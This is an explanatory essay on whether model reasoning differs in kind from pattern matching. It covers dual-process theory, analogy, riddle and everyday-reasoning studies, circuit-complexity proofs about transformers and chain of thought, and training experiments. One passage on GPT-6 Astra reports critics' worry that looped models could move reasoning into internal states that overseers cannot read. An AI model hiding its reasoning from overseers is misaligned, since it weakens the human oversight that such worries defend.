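Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, replied that the Linda question is ambiguous. About 30% to 40% of people seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, as it might in conversation. About another 18% seem to read the second option as the chance that she is a feminist, given that she is a bank teller. On either reading, the popular answer is reasonable and can be explained without an associative system. These readings would cover about half of the participants, but many of the rest still seem to have made a mistake. Gigerenzer and Regier also pointed out that the correct answer requires applying only one rule once. So the Linda problem sets similarity against a rule, but it provides little evidence about chains of inference.

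Another difficulty is that the two answers may come one after the other. Mugg (2013), in *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-System Hypothesis*, found no evidence in any of Sloman's examples that people held both beliefs at once. Sloman's evidence for the Linda problem was how it felt to him, to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and to five of Sloman's colleagues, all of whom knew what was at stake.

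Defenders of the distinction have since given up much of it. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) reject Criterion S as a requirement and now speak of two types of process instead of two systems. They also deny that fast thinking is always associative and biased, or that slow thinking is always abstract and correct. Type 1 processes run automatically and supply a default answer, and Type 2 processes may then intervene. The defining features of Type 2 are that it relies heavily on working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about, and that it lets people reason about a supposition without confusing it with what they believe. Evans and Stanovich regard this as a difference in kind, not only of degree.

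Some of the evidence comes from arguments in which logic and belief conflict. In one experiment that Mugg describes, participants read that no members of a committee were women and that some US senators were members, and had to say what followed. The correct answer, that some senators are not women, is also something people believe, and 83% got it right. When an argument of the same form was about Arabian sheikhs and US governors, only 67% correctly chose "some sheikhs are not governors". The tempting alternative was that no sheikhs are governors, which is true but does not follow. *Dual Processing in Reasoning* showed that reasoning draws on a limited resource when belief and logic conflict. Doing a second task at the same time made people reason worse in those cases, but not when belief and logic agreed.

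De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviewed work on logic, morality and cooperation, and found that later studies and replications of such results often showed small effects or none. He concludes that there is no solid ground for thinking that some answers can't be reached by intuition. In one of his examples, people choose one of two trays and win a prize if they draw a red marble from it. One tray has 1 red marble in 10 and the other has 9 in 100. Many people choose the second, which has more red marbles. On the older theory, people have to deliberate to see that 10% is better than 9%, but if De Neys is right, they can also see it intuitively.

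The surviving part of the two-system theory is a fairly modest claim about mechanism. Some human thinking depends on holding intermediate results in a small store, and a second task can disrupt it. Language models have a rough counterpart in the chain of thought, which also holds intermediate results. Even if the two types of thinking differ in kind, a single brain carries out both, so the theory gives no reason to think that a single network couldn't do the same.

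### Analogy

Analogy is hard to place on either side. It depends on likeness, as association does, but a good analogy can join two things that look nothing like each other. Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) sets out how this can work. Suppose someone knows the solar system well, but knows about the atom only that the nucleus is much heavier than an electron and attracts it. They can then proceed as follows:

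1. Describe the solar system. The sun is yellow, and it is hotter and more massive than the planets. It attracts them, and because of the attraction and the difference in mass the planets revolve around it.
2. Pair each object with exactly one other: the sun with the nucleus, a planet with an electron.
3. Drop the properties of single objects, such as being yellow.
4. Look for relations that hold in both cases. "More massive than" and "attracts" do.
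5. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one. "Hotter than" is a relation too, but it plays no part in why planets revolve, so it goes.
6. Carry over whatever the system contains that the new case still lacks. The electron should revolve around the nucleus.

The conclusion is only a guess, and physicists later gave up the picture of electrons in orbits. But no resemblance between a star and a nucleus could have suggested that conclusion. (Gentner called the preference in the fifth step "systematicity", but Fodor and Pylyshyn used the word differently.) Gentner and two colleagues later wrote a program that carries out the matching, so it can be done mechanically. The process is pattern matching in that it compares a new case with a stored one, but it also requires the parts to fit together consistently, which a loose sense of likeness does not guarantee.

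The program receives the description in the first step ready-made. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that most of the thinking goes into producing that description. He illustrated the point with puzzles about strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should mrrjjj change to? One reasonable answer is mrrkkk, which replaces the letter in the last group with the next letter of the alphabet. Someone who notices that the groups have one, two and three letters can instead answer mrrjjjj, which increases the last group's length from three to four. The second answer depends on seeing that length matters, which is an example of what James called sagacity.

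In *Analogy as the Core of Cognition* (2001), Hofstadter argued that this sort of perception runs through all thought. Recognising a chair means seeing it as like earlier chairs, and a scientific discovery is a more surprising case of the same thing. If so, recognition and reasoning differ in degree. But if every act of recognition is an analogy, the view is too broad to explain why one person finds only mrrkkk and another finds mrrjjjj, since both are thinking by analogy.

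In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates the first reasoning models, on analogy puzzles made from letter strings, grids of digits, word pairs and stories. GPT-3 did as well as or better than university students on most of them, but the students were better at matching stories by their causal structure. Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically for such problems, though its training text may well have included similar ones.

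Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell therefore changed the alphabet. In an alphabet that begins a, u, c, d, the letter after a is u, so a solver has to use the printed order instead of the usual one. People did nearly as well as before, but GPT-3 and the early GPT-4 got worse as the alphabet became stranger. Webb and colleagues answered that the models had trouble counting along an unfamiliar list, which is a different skill from seeing the analogy. GPT-4 performed about as well as people when it could write and run code to do the counting.

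Both sides have a point. A model that sees the relation but loses its place in the list has still found the analogy. But people kept their place without a program, so the original models lacked something that people bring to such problems. These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The exchange still shows how a failure at one step can look like the absence of a whole ability.

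### Mistakes that people and models share

A more direct way to compare people and models is to look at their mistakes. Believable conclusions mislead both. Evans, Barston and Pollard found in 1983 that people accepted invalid arguments 71% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 10% of the time when it was not. They accepted valid arguments 89% and 56% of the time, respectively, so they were responding to logic as well as belief. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) that several large models also judged arguments more accurately when the logical answer agreed with common belief.

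Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for the same thing in everyday life. They wrote 433 short scenarios, each with a missing word and two options. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the choice is whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because turning around doesn't change Ali's location. The researchers gave the scenarios to 46 language models and, in sets of 55, to 142 people.

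People got 71% right, where guessing would give 50%. They got 92% right when an action changed an object's state, as when Ali fills a cup, and 79% when it didn't. On questions about north and south, they got 64% right when the landmark was distant, such as Chicago, and 58% when it was near, such as a painting. Of the models, Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small one from Google, best matched people's answers, and it scored 61%. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, its preference for the right answer had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy.

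Changing a single word sometimes had a much larger effect. Told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1% said the same when the coffee was replaced with stew. People also sometimes fail to apply a rule they know. In earlier work that Studdiford and Lupyan cite, people who could state the difference between odd and even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number.

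The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier positions in the text. For each scenario they wrote three variants that changed the right answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south", and three that changed only the content, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain. They ran the model on the original scenario, swapped in one head's output from a variant, and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers shifted. Some heads responded mainly to the relation and others mainly to the content. Switching off the content heads quickly destroyed the match with human answers, while switching off the relation heads did less damage than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning also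 relies heavily on pattern matching.

Part of the result for models was to be expected. If people find Chicago easier than a painting, a head that ignores the difference between them can't help predict that, so content heads were always likely to matter more for matching human mistakes. Switching off the content heads also reduced the model's accuracy more than switching off the relation heads, but the statistical evidence for that difference is much weaker.

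The case about people is even weaker, because nobody examined their internal processing. Some of their mistakes may be reasonable interpretations, as in the Linda problem. Someone who hears that stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove will probably assume that Ali means to heat the stew, because otherwise there is little reason to mention the stove. At least one published example has no correct option. Mark is north of Milwaukee and then goes west, which puts him northwest of the city, but the options are northeast and southeast.

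Studdiford and Lupyan checked whether people were careless by asking a second group some questions twice. People tended to repeat their mistakes and even defended them in writing. This rules out random guessing as the main explanation, but people would also repeat a mistake if they read the question in the same unintended way both times. The paper reports 46 models and 70 retested people in its results, but 25 and 49 in its methods section.

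### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, found that people and models made opposite mistakes. They changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Another original asks what has keys but can't open locks, and the answer is a piano. The altered version asks what has keys and can open locks, so a locksmith is a correct answer.

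Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred adults, who each answered six questions with no time limit, got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

The models differed a great deal from one another:

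| Model | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |

Opus is larger and more capable than Haiku, yet it did much worse on the altered riddles. Memory seems to be part of the reason. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Opus reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly and Haiku 10%. In general, the better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. James would have predicted something similar for a brakeman on a train whose stove works differently.

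The models responded to the content of the questions as well as their form. They looked for a trick in 82.7% of the real riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones, a smaller difference than for people, whose figures were 63.3% and 11.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly had the problem of responding to form over content. The researchers ran every model with its extended reasoning switched off and asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, while the people could think for as long as they liked. In Evans and Stanovich's terms, the experiment compared people who were free to use both types of process with models largely confined to their first response.

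### Does it follow that the gap is one of degree?

People both match patterns and reason, but this does not show that reasoning is just more pattern matching. For that, people would have to reason *by* matching patterns, including when they work through a long and unfamiliar problem, and none of these experiments tested whether they do. The everyday scenarios take only a step or two. A mathematician and a ten-year-old may both say that the stew gets warmer, so we can't use that answer to judge which of them can prove a theorem.

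People's answers, like language models' answers, can change when an irrelevant word changes. Critics often conclude from such changes that a model isn't reasoning, but by that standard people aren't either. To keep the conclusion, critics have to point to something more that people can do, such as noticing the mistake and working the problem out properly. Studdiford and Lupyan say that people can do this, but their experiment does not measure how often they do.

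Opposite mistakes do not show that people and models work differently, either. Most people seldom hear riddles, while models have read thousands of them along with the answers. If both relied on the same process of expecting what is usual, models would expect a trick and most people would not. To separate the effects of training history from those of mechanism, researchers would have to test people who know as many riddles as the models do.

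Results from the strongest models also weaken the link between resembling people and reasoning well. On the everyday scenarios, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above people, and their answers resembled human answers less than those of weaker models did. The stronger models improved partly by no longer making mistakes that people make, so resembling people can't be what makes a model reason well.

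DeepSeek-R1 did resemble people in one way. It wrote longer chains of thought for the scenarios that people more often got wrong, even after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for the type of question. Perhaps the same problems require more work from both, or perhaps some of the questions were unclear and the model used the extra words to work out what they meant.

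## What is proved about computing in layers and in written steps

Some problems may require a model to write more, as DeepSeek-R1 did, or a better-trained model might solve them in a single forward pass. Computer scientists have partly settled this question with proofs that hold for every possible setting of a network's weights. These proofs bear on the computational sense of "in kind".

### One layer at a time

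A transformer works on every position in the text at once, one layer after another. A result in the tenth layer can use results from the ninth, but not others from the tenth, because the network computes those at the same time. The number of layers therefore limits the length of a chain of results in which each depends on the one before. A wider network computes more results side by side, and a longer prompt adds positions, but neither allows a longer chain.

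Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved what this means for a single layer. Their prompt lists everyone's mother, then each mother's profession, and asks for the profession of John's mother. In the proof, three imaginary people share the problem. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows the professions, and Xavier must answer the question. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace only has to tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that only Helen matters, so she has to send the whole list, which takes n log₂ n bits if there are n mothers and n possible professions.

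An attention layer has the same problem. It computes the answer from a weighted sum over the text, and the part of the sum that comes from the professions can't depend on the fact that John's mother is Helen. If the layer has H attention heads and each passes on d numbers of p bits, that part carries H(d + 1)p bits. When this is less than n log₂ n, for a list of n people, the layer must get some questions wrong. A layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number carries 198,144 bits, so the theorem guarantees errors once the list is longer than about 14,000 people. The minimum error rate it guarantees is never more than a third.

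The proof doesn't extend to two layers, since the first could find Helen and the second could look up her profession. A single layer could also do this in two runs, by writing "John's mother is Helen" after the first.

### What a fixed number of layers can do

What 50 or 100 layers can do is less obvious, because a network can sometimes do in parallel what a person would do in sequence. Suppose someone presses a light switch 1,000 times and we want to know whether the light ends up on. A person might track the light press by press, but a network can count all the presses in one layer and then check whether the total is even.

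To find out which problems allow this sort of rearrangement, theorists compare transformers with circuits. A circuit consists of gates, each of which turns some zeros and ones into a single zero or one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length n. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that a family can solve under these conditions:

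- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Except for NOT, a gate can have any number of inputs.
- The depth is the same for every n.
- The size grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

Majority gates make counting possible, and TC⁰ turns out to contain multiplication, division and sorting, so it is a fairly capable class.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that one forward pass of a transformer can't solve any problem outside TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that such proofs work by replacing every operation in a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth, using majority gates for the averages that attention computes, and then joining the circuits. Since the number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the input, neither does the depth of the combined circuit.

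The result depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal allow a number of bits proportional to log n, which is enough to record a position in the text or to average over all of it. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, which is not far from the precision used in practice. If the number of bits stays fixed as the text grows, one pass is limited to AC⁰, a weaker class whose circuits lack majority gates and provably can't solve the light switch problem for long inputs. A transformer with unlimited precision could do more, but no real machine has that.

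The proofs also usually require the circuit family to be uniform, meaning that one simple procedure generates the circuit for any n. Otherwise someone could design each circuit separately and build information about the answers into it.

### Five objects in a row

Five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and a list of swaps says which two positions to exchange. We want to know the final order. Take four swaps:

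| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | A B C D E |
| positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| positions 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| positions 1 and 4 | D C E B A |

A model that writes the order after every swap can easily work out each new line, because it needs only the line before and the next swap. This is no harder at the millionth swap than at the first.

A model that writes nothing can't solve this by counting, because the order of the swaps matters. Exchanging positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives B C A D E, but reversing the order of those swaps gives C A B D E. The model can instead combine neighbouring swaps. The first two together turn any row into its second, third, first, fourth and fifth objects. The last two turn any row into its fourth, second, fifth, first and third objects. Applying the second rule to B C A D E gives D C E B A, as before.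 Four swaps take two rounds of combining, 1,024 swaps take ten, and each doubling of the list adds one more round.

That growth is slow, but the network has a fixed number of layers. For up to four objects, a cleverer method needs only a fixed number of rounds, however long the list is. Nobody has found such a method for five. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that one would mean TC⁰ also contains every other problem in a class called NC¹. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows no faster than log n. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, in which case no transformer can follow five objects through arbitrarily long lists in one pass.

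He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a version of this puzzle in which each move is one of the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Networks with two, four and eight layers that wrote no intermediate steps kept track of the order for about 8, 30 and 110 moves, respectively. Networks that wrote the order after every move made no errors at any length tested, up to 128 moves.

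### How much writing adds

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer gains from writing, depending on how the number of written steps grows with the length n of the input. With some later improvements by others, the results are:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
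| proportional to log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to n | also anything that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states, such as the order of five objects |
| up to any fixed power of n | exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| unlimited | anything that a computer can compute |

A short chain adds nothing because a wide enough network could check every possible chain in parallel and keep the one in which every token is correct. For a million input tokens, log₂ n is about 20, and 20 written tokens that are each 0 or 1 allow about a million different chains. A million written tokens allow far too many chains to check this way.

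For the fourth row, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step the transformer writes down only what changed: the symbol written, the direction of movement and the new internal state. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up all the earlier movements, finds the machine's last visit to that position and reads the symbol written then. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run a transformer in a number of operations roughly proportional to the square of the total text length, so a transformer that writes a chain of polynomial length can solve only problems that are solvable in polynomial time.

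These constructions idealise the network slightly, for instance by assuming that attention is divided equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. They can also require very long chains. A problem that takes n² steps on an input of n tokens requires a chain of 100 million steps when the input is 10,000 tokens long. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running so many passes through a large model is probably impractical.

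### Shortcuts and loops

Combining neighbours, as in the five-object puzzle, works for any process with a fixed number of states. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can always simulate such a process with a number of layers that grows only with log n, and that a fixed number of layers is often enough. They call these solutions shortcuts, although the solutions are in principle exact.

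Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 such processes, using sequences of 100 steps. For every process, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences like those in training. But on the light switch problem, accuracy fell when presses were more or less common than in training, and when sequences were longer. The networks' shortcut seems to have been to count the presses and learn which totals are even, so they failed on totals they had rarely seen. Transformers stayed perfectly accurate when they wrote the state at every step and had been biased towards recent text. So two methods that compute the same function can generalise very differently.

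A *looped transformer* runs some of its layers several times, with the same weights each time, before producing a token. This adds depth without adding weights, and the number of loops can grow with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that, for an input of length n, a number of loops proportional to log n is enough to simulate any process with a fixed number of states, and to decide whether a network of one-way links contains a route from one point to another.

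The route problem is a simple model of inference if the points are statements and a link means that one statement implies another. The network first marks the pairs of points with a direct link. In each later round, it marks a pair if it has already found a route from the first point to some third point and from there to the second. This doubles the length of the routes it can find, so seven of these later rounds cover routes of up to 128 links. If the usual conjectures hold, writing a number of tokens proportional to log n would not be enough to solve this problem. A loop is more powerful than a token here because it updates the network's whole internal state at every position, whereas a token passes on only one word or piece of a word.

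The same reasoning gives problem sizes that an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle. For n steps of a process with a fixed number of states, 4 log₂ n + 5 layers are enough, with the logarithm rounded up, so 29 layers are enough for 64 steps and 77 for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 steps for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, which don't match its formula.) For the route problem, 32 layers can handle 128 points, but the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, which is about two million here.

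In experiments on the five-object puzzle, Merrill and Sabharwal found that adding about five layers doubled the number of moves a network could follow, while doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven moves. If these trends continue, following 100 moves would take about 16 layers at a width of 512, or six layers at a width of about 840,000. An experiment by He and colleagues needed only eight layers for a similar number of moves. The exact figures therefore depend on the training, but both experiments suggest that depth is what matters.

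Loops also have a limit. In the route problem, each conclusion follows from a single earlier one. When a rule needs two or more premises, as in "if A and B, then C", theorists believe that deciding what follows can require a long sequence of steps that cannot be shortened to log n steps, or even to a power of log n. Many mathematical proofs use rules like this. A transformer can still solve such problems by writing a polynomial number of steps.

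### GPT-6 Astra

Looped transformers became news in September 2026, when press reports suggested that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra was one. Critics worried that reasoning earlier models had written out would now happen in the model's internal states, where nobody can read it. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treated the design as a rumour. According to *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki replied that the reports were confused and that the depth of the company's current frontier models, "including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

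Pachocki was referring to the depth of the whole computation, so running a layer twice should count as two layers. His statement therefore rules out dozens of loops through a stack with as many layers as GPT-4's, but it allows two loops through such a stack or several through a shorter one. It doesn't establish whether Astra has loops, and we can't convert it into a number of layers because OpenAI has not published how many GPT-4 has.

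Two passes through the same layers may be about as many as developers want at present. Raschka reports that two passes gave the best trade-off for Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight looped model, and that more passes barely improved it and made training much slower. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compared two ways of doubling the computation for each token: running the same layers twice and having twice as many layers. Running the layers twice gave 67% to 81% of the improvement in predicting text that doubling their number gave, with about 48% fewer weights.

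The effect of doubling the number of layers depends on the problem. For processes with a fixed number of states, going from 32 to 64 layers raises the length guaranteed by Merrill and Sabharwal's formula from 64 steps to 16,384. For problems that can't be rearranged, it only doubles the number of steps in one pass. Writing a 10,000-token chain of thought runs all the layers 10,000 times. If Pachocki's statement is right, Astra still has to write out steps when a problem requires a very long sequence of dependent steps.

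### Conjectures, long inputs and learning

Several of these results rest on unproved conjectures. *Applicative theories can count*, a logic paper from November 2026, still lists the separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ as an open problem. If the two classes were equal, a transformer could follow five objects through a list of any length in one pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might contain every problem solvable in polynomial time. A wide enough network could then do in one pass whatever it can do with a chain of polynomial length. Hardly anyone expects this, but until someone rules it out, the claim that writing out steps adds power is conditional, at least when precision grows with log n.

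The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, but every real model has a maximum input length. For any one length, a large enough circuit could store all the answers, like Block's conversation machine. The theorems also don't give the length at which a model would start to fail. In a 2025 discussion on the blog Computational Complexity, one participant remarked that such results are hard to match to real networks, where "shallow" can still mean hundreds of layers.

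A problem counts as outside TC⁰ even if circuits fail on only a tiny share of inputs, which might never come up in practice. This is another common objection, and a fair one for many of the results. It doesn't apply to the five-object puzzle, for which He and colleagues prove that, if the conjecture holds, one pass does almost no better than guessing on long random sequences of moves.

Finally, a network may never learn to compute what it could. In He and colleagues' experiments, four-layer networks could follow about 30 moves in one pass, so they had enough depth to combine two moves for each written step. Yet networks trained to write the order less often than after every move did no better than chance. Theorems about what networks can compute don't explain this failure, so the cause must lie in the training. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) addresses learning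 and concludes that this kind of training leads to reasoning "only with the right data", as the rest of its title puts it. Nadgir and colleagues' sample-efficiency theorems are also about learning.

Larger models show the same gap. He and colleagues gave Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-32B the puzzle in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight, although in theory writing out the steps makes the puzzle easy at any length. Without a chain of thought, it and smaller Qwen3 models were right at most 3% of the time, even after only four rotations and even on a version that requires only counting. He and colleagues present these results as agreeing with their theorems. The results don't contradict the theorems, but a network with dozens of layers has more than enough depth for four steps,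 so lack of depth is a poor explanation for the failures at four rotations.

### Is "more steps" a difference in kind?

For inputs up to any given length, the difference between one pass and many is one of degree. A deeper network can follow a longer list, and for some problems a few extra layers let it handle much longer inputs. The difference becomes one of kind only when a single network must work at every length. If the conjecture is right, no fixed number of layers is enough to solve the five-object puzzle at every length, but a network that writes out its steps can do it. In the same way, a multiplication table only covers numbers up to a fixed size, while long multiplication works for numbers of any size.

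But this boundary doesn't separate pattern matching from reasoning. Five objects have 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries contains every step the puzzle could require. A system that looks up one entry after another and writes down each result can follow a list of swaps of any length. Each step is memorisation, but together the steps can do what no single pass can, if the conjecture holds.

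The number of steps in a problem doesn't determine whether it calls for ad hoc reasoning. Following a list of swaps takes one step per swap, but the routine is known in advance. The question about Tesla and radon takes only two steps, which fit easily into one pass, but a model that has never seen such a question still has to find them. The theorems cover how many steps a network can carry out, but not how it could find the right ones.

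## Training experiments on when models learn steps

In the five-object puzzle, some networks never learned a method they had enough layers to carry out. To find out what training does teach, researchers generate artificial training data, so they know which problems a model has seen and can rule out memorisation when it solves a new one. The results bear mainly on the generalisation sense of the question.

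### Long chains from short contexts

Nadgir and colleagues asked how a model can learn long chains of reasoning when any training set contains at most a tiny share of the possible ones. They answer that the next token sometimes depends on only a short stretch of the text before it. In those cases, a model has to learn only which tokens can follow each stretch, and it can join these steps into chains that were not in its training set.

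They describe this with a *de Bruijn graph*. Each node is a context, the last c tokens. When the model writes a token, the context drops its oldest token and adds the new one, which moves the model along an edge to another node. With c = 2, writing 5 after 3 and 7 moves it from the node (3, 7) to the node (7, 5). A complete chain of reasoning is a path from a starting node to an answer node. The graph has no loops, so every path ends.

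Suppose the vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 19 and the context is two numbers long. In Nadgir and colleagues' graph, a new number must be at least as large as the one that drops out. When the two are equal, a tie-breaking rule decides whether the graph includes the step. Three numbers identify an edge: the one that stays, the one that drops out and the one that comes in. The number that stays can take 20 values, and the other two can form 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 pairs. The graph therefore has at most 20 × 210 = 4,200 edges.

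It has far more paths. Some go from (0, 0) to (19, 19) using only numbers from 2 to 17 in between, with each number larger than the one two places before it. In these paths, the numbers in odd places form one rising sequence and those in even places form another. If each sequence has t numbers, each can be chosen in C(16, t) ways, the number of ways to pick t numbers out of 16. Summing C(16, t)² for t from 0 to 16 gives 601,080,390 paths of this kind.

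Nadgir and colleagues prove three theorems that make this general, for a vocabulary of V tokens:

- *Theorem 1.* Covering a share 1 − ε of the paths takes, on average, at most E/ε random examples, where E is the number of edges. A path counts as covered if each of its edges occurs somewhere in the examples, even if the whole path never does.
- *Theorem 2.* There is a graph with at most Vᶜ(V + 1)/2 edges and at least as many paths as the sum of C(V − 2m, t)ᶜ over all t from 0 to V − 2m. The whole number m limits how many start and answer nodes the graph may have.
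- *Theorem 3.* In that graph, paths of at most 2c + 1 steps are enough to include every edge, while the longest path has at least c(V − 2m + 1) steps.

In the example, m is 2, which allows two start nodes and two answer nodes. Covering 95% of the paths takes at most 4,200 / 0.05 = 84,000 examples on average, or about one example for every 7,000 paths. Together, the paths of five steps or fewer include every edge, but at least one path has 34 or more steps.

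The first theorem holds because an edge that occurs in fewer paths takes longer to appear in random examples but is also needed for fewer paths, and these two effects cancel. The third holds because two steps are enough to replace both numbers in a context, so any edge is within two steps of a start and two steps of an answer. Counting the edge itself, that makes at most five steps.

These theorems describe the data and don't guarantee that a network will learn the edges or join them into paths. Nadgir and colleagues therefore trained small transformers, with about 800,000 weights, on random paths. The networks needed about seven examples per edge to assign a reasonable probability to 95% of all paths. For some graphs, the training data included only about one path in 100 billion, so the networks can't have memorised the rest. They also assigned a reasonable probability to paths much longer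 than any in training.

In another experiment, Nadgir and colleagues disguised the paths by swapping tokens for one another, using a different set of swaps for each block of 4, 8 or 16 positions. A learner that worked out the swaps would have needed about as many examples as before. The transformers needed as many as if each block had its own separate steps, which shows that they had learned the steps visible in the text and missed the simpler structure behind them.

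### Equations and stories

Real problems seldom come with such short contexts, but a solver can create them by writing down the current state of the problem. Nadgir and colleagues tested this by taking Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, and fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a narrow set of examples. One task was to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some versions of the model wrote each operation, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", and then the resulting equation, −4(2x + 13) = −132. A solver can continue from that equation and ignore everything before it. Other versions wrote the resulting equation less often or not at all.

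After 50,000 training examples, the version that wrote the equation after every operation got 97.3% of new problems right. The version that listed operations but never wrote an equation got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% of a version that answered immediately. The results were nearly the same when every version trained on the same amount of text, which left the most successful one with about half as many examples. That version's accuracy fell noticeably once equations needed more than 12 operations, the most in its training data. Its skill therefore did not extend to much longer problems, although one might have hoped it would, given Theorem 3.

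Writing every equation also made the model fragile. Nadgir and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides, which doesn't change the solution but which the model has to undo. When they did this 30% of the time, the version that wrote every equation solved 190 problems, compared with 428 for the version that wrote none. The version without equations seems to have depended little on its own steps. Even without interference, 16.6% of its correct answers followed incorrect steps, compared with none for the version that wrote every equation. Some of this fragility is to be expected of real multistep inference, because a reasoner that relies on its intermediate results will do worse when someone alters them.

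The other task used stories. In a short example, Nicholas puts a harmonica in a canvas bag and leaves, and Julia moves it to a leather pouch. The model has to say where Nicholas will look for it. The real stories had 20 actions and several objects. Nadgir and colleagues compared three kinds of written reasoning:

| What the model wrote before answering | Median length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
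| Every event, followed by the relevant locations and beliefs | 852 | 86.6% |
| Every event, followed by a note of what it changed | 648 | 43.8% |
| Only the events that affected the answer | 38 | 69.4% |

The long narration did worst, so extra text alone does not explain the benefit of recording locations and beliefs. The 38-token version also included the current answer after each event, which may be why it did better than a narration 17 times as long.

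Nadgir and colleagues tested whether larger models reason in this way without special training by letting two Qwen3 models read only the question and the most recent part of their own chains of thought. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the 14-billion-parameter model needed only its last 70 tokens to keep 75% of its usual accuracy, although its correct solutions averaged about a thousand tokens. It needed 400 tokens on harder mathematics and 900 on graduate-level science questions. When it instead read the same number of earlier tokens picked at random, it kept 0%, 2% and 27% of its accuracy, respectively.

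This is good evidence that much of the reasoning on these tests is local. But each recent token also carries information that the network gathered from the text before it, so the restriction may still let through some information from outside the window.

### What the scale leaves out

The experiments support a claim about which training data produce reliable steps. But Nadgir and colleagues' scale, which runs from step-by-step reasoning to pattern recognition as the next token depends on more of the earlier text, is a definition that doesn't always match ordinary usage. The token after "the atomic number of radon is" depends on very little text, which puts it near the reasoning end, but most people would call it a memorised fact. A mathematician who combines a lemma from page 2 with another from page 40 relies on distant text, but few people would call that pattern recognition.

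The definition also affects how we interpret the equation results. A model that lists operations without equations might match an equation to similar ones with the answer 10, or it might solve the equation inside the network without using the steps it wrote. Either could produce a right answer after wrong steps. The model is also small, so a larger one might manage longer calculations without writing equations.

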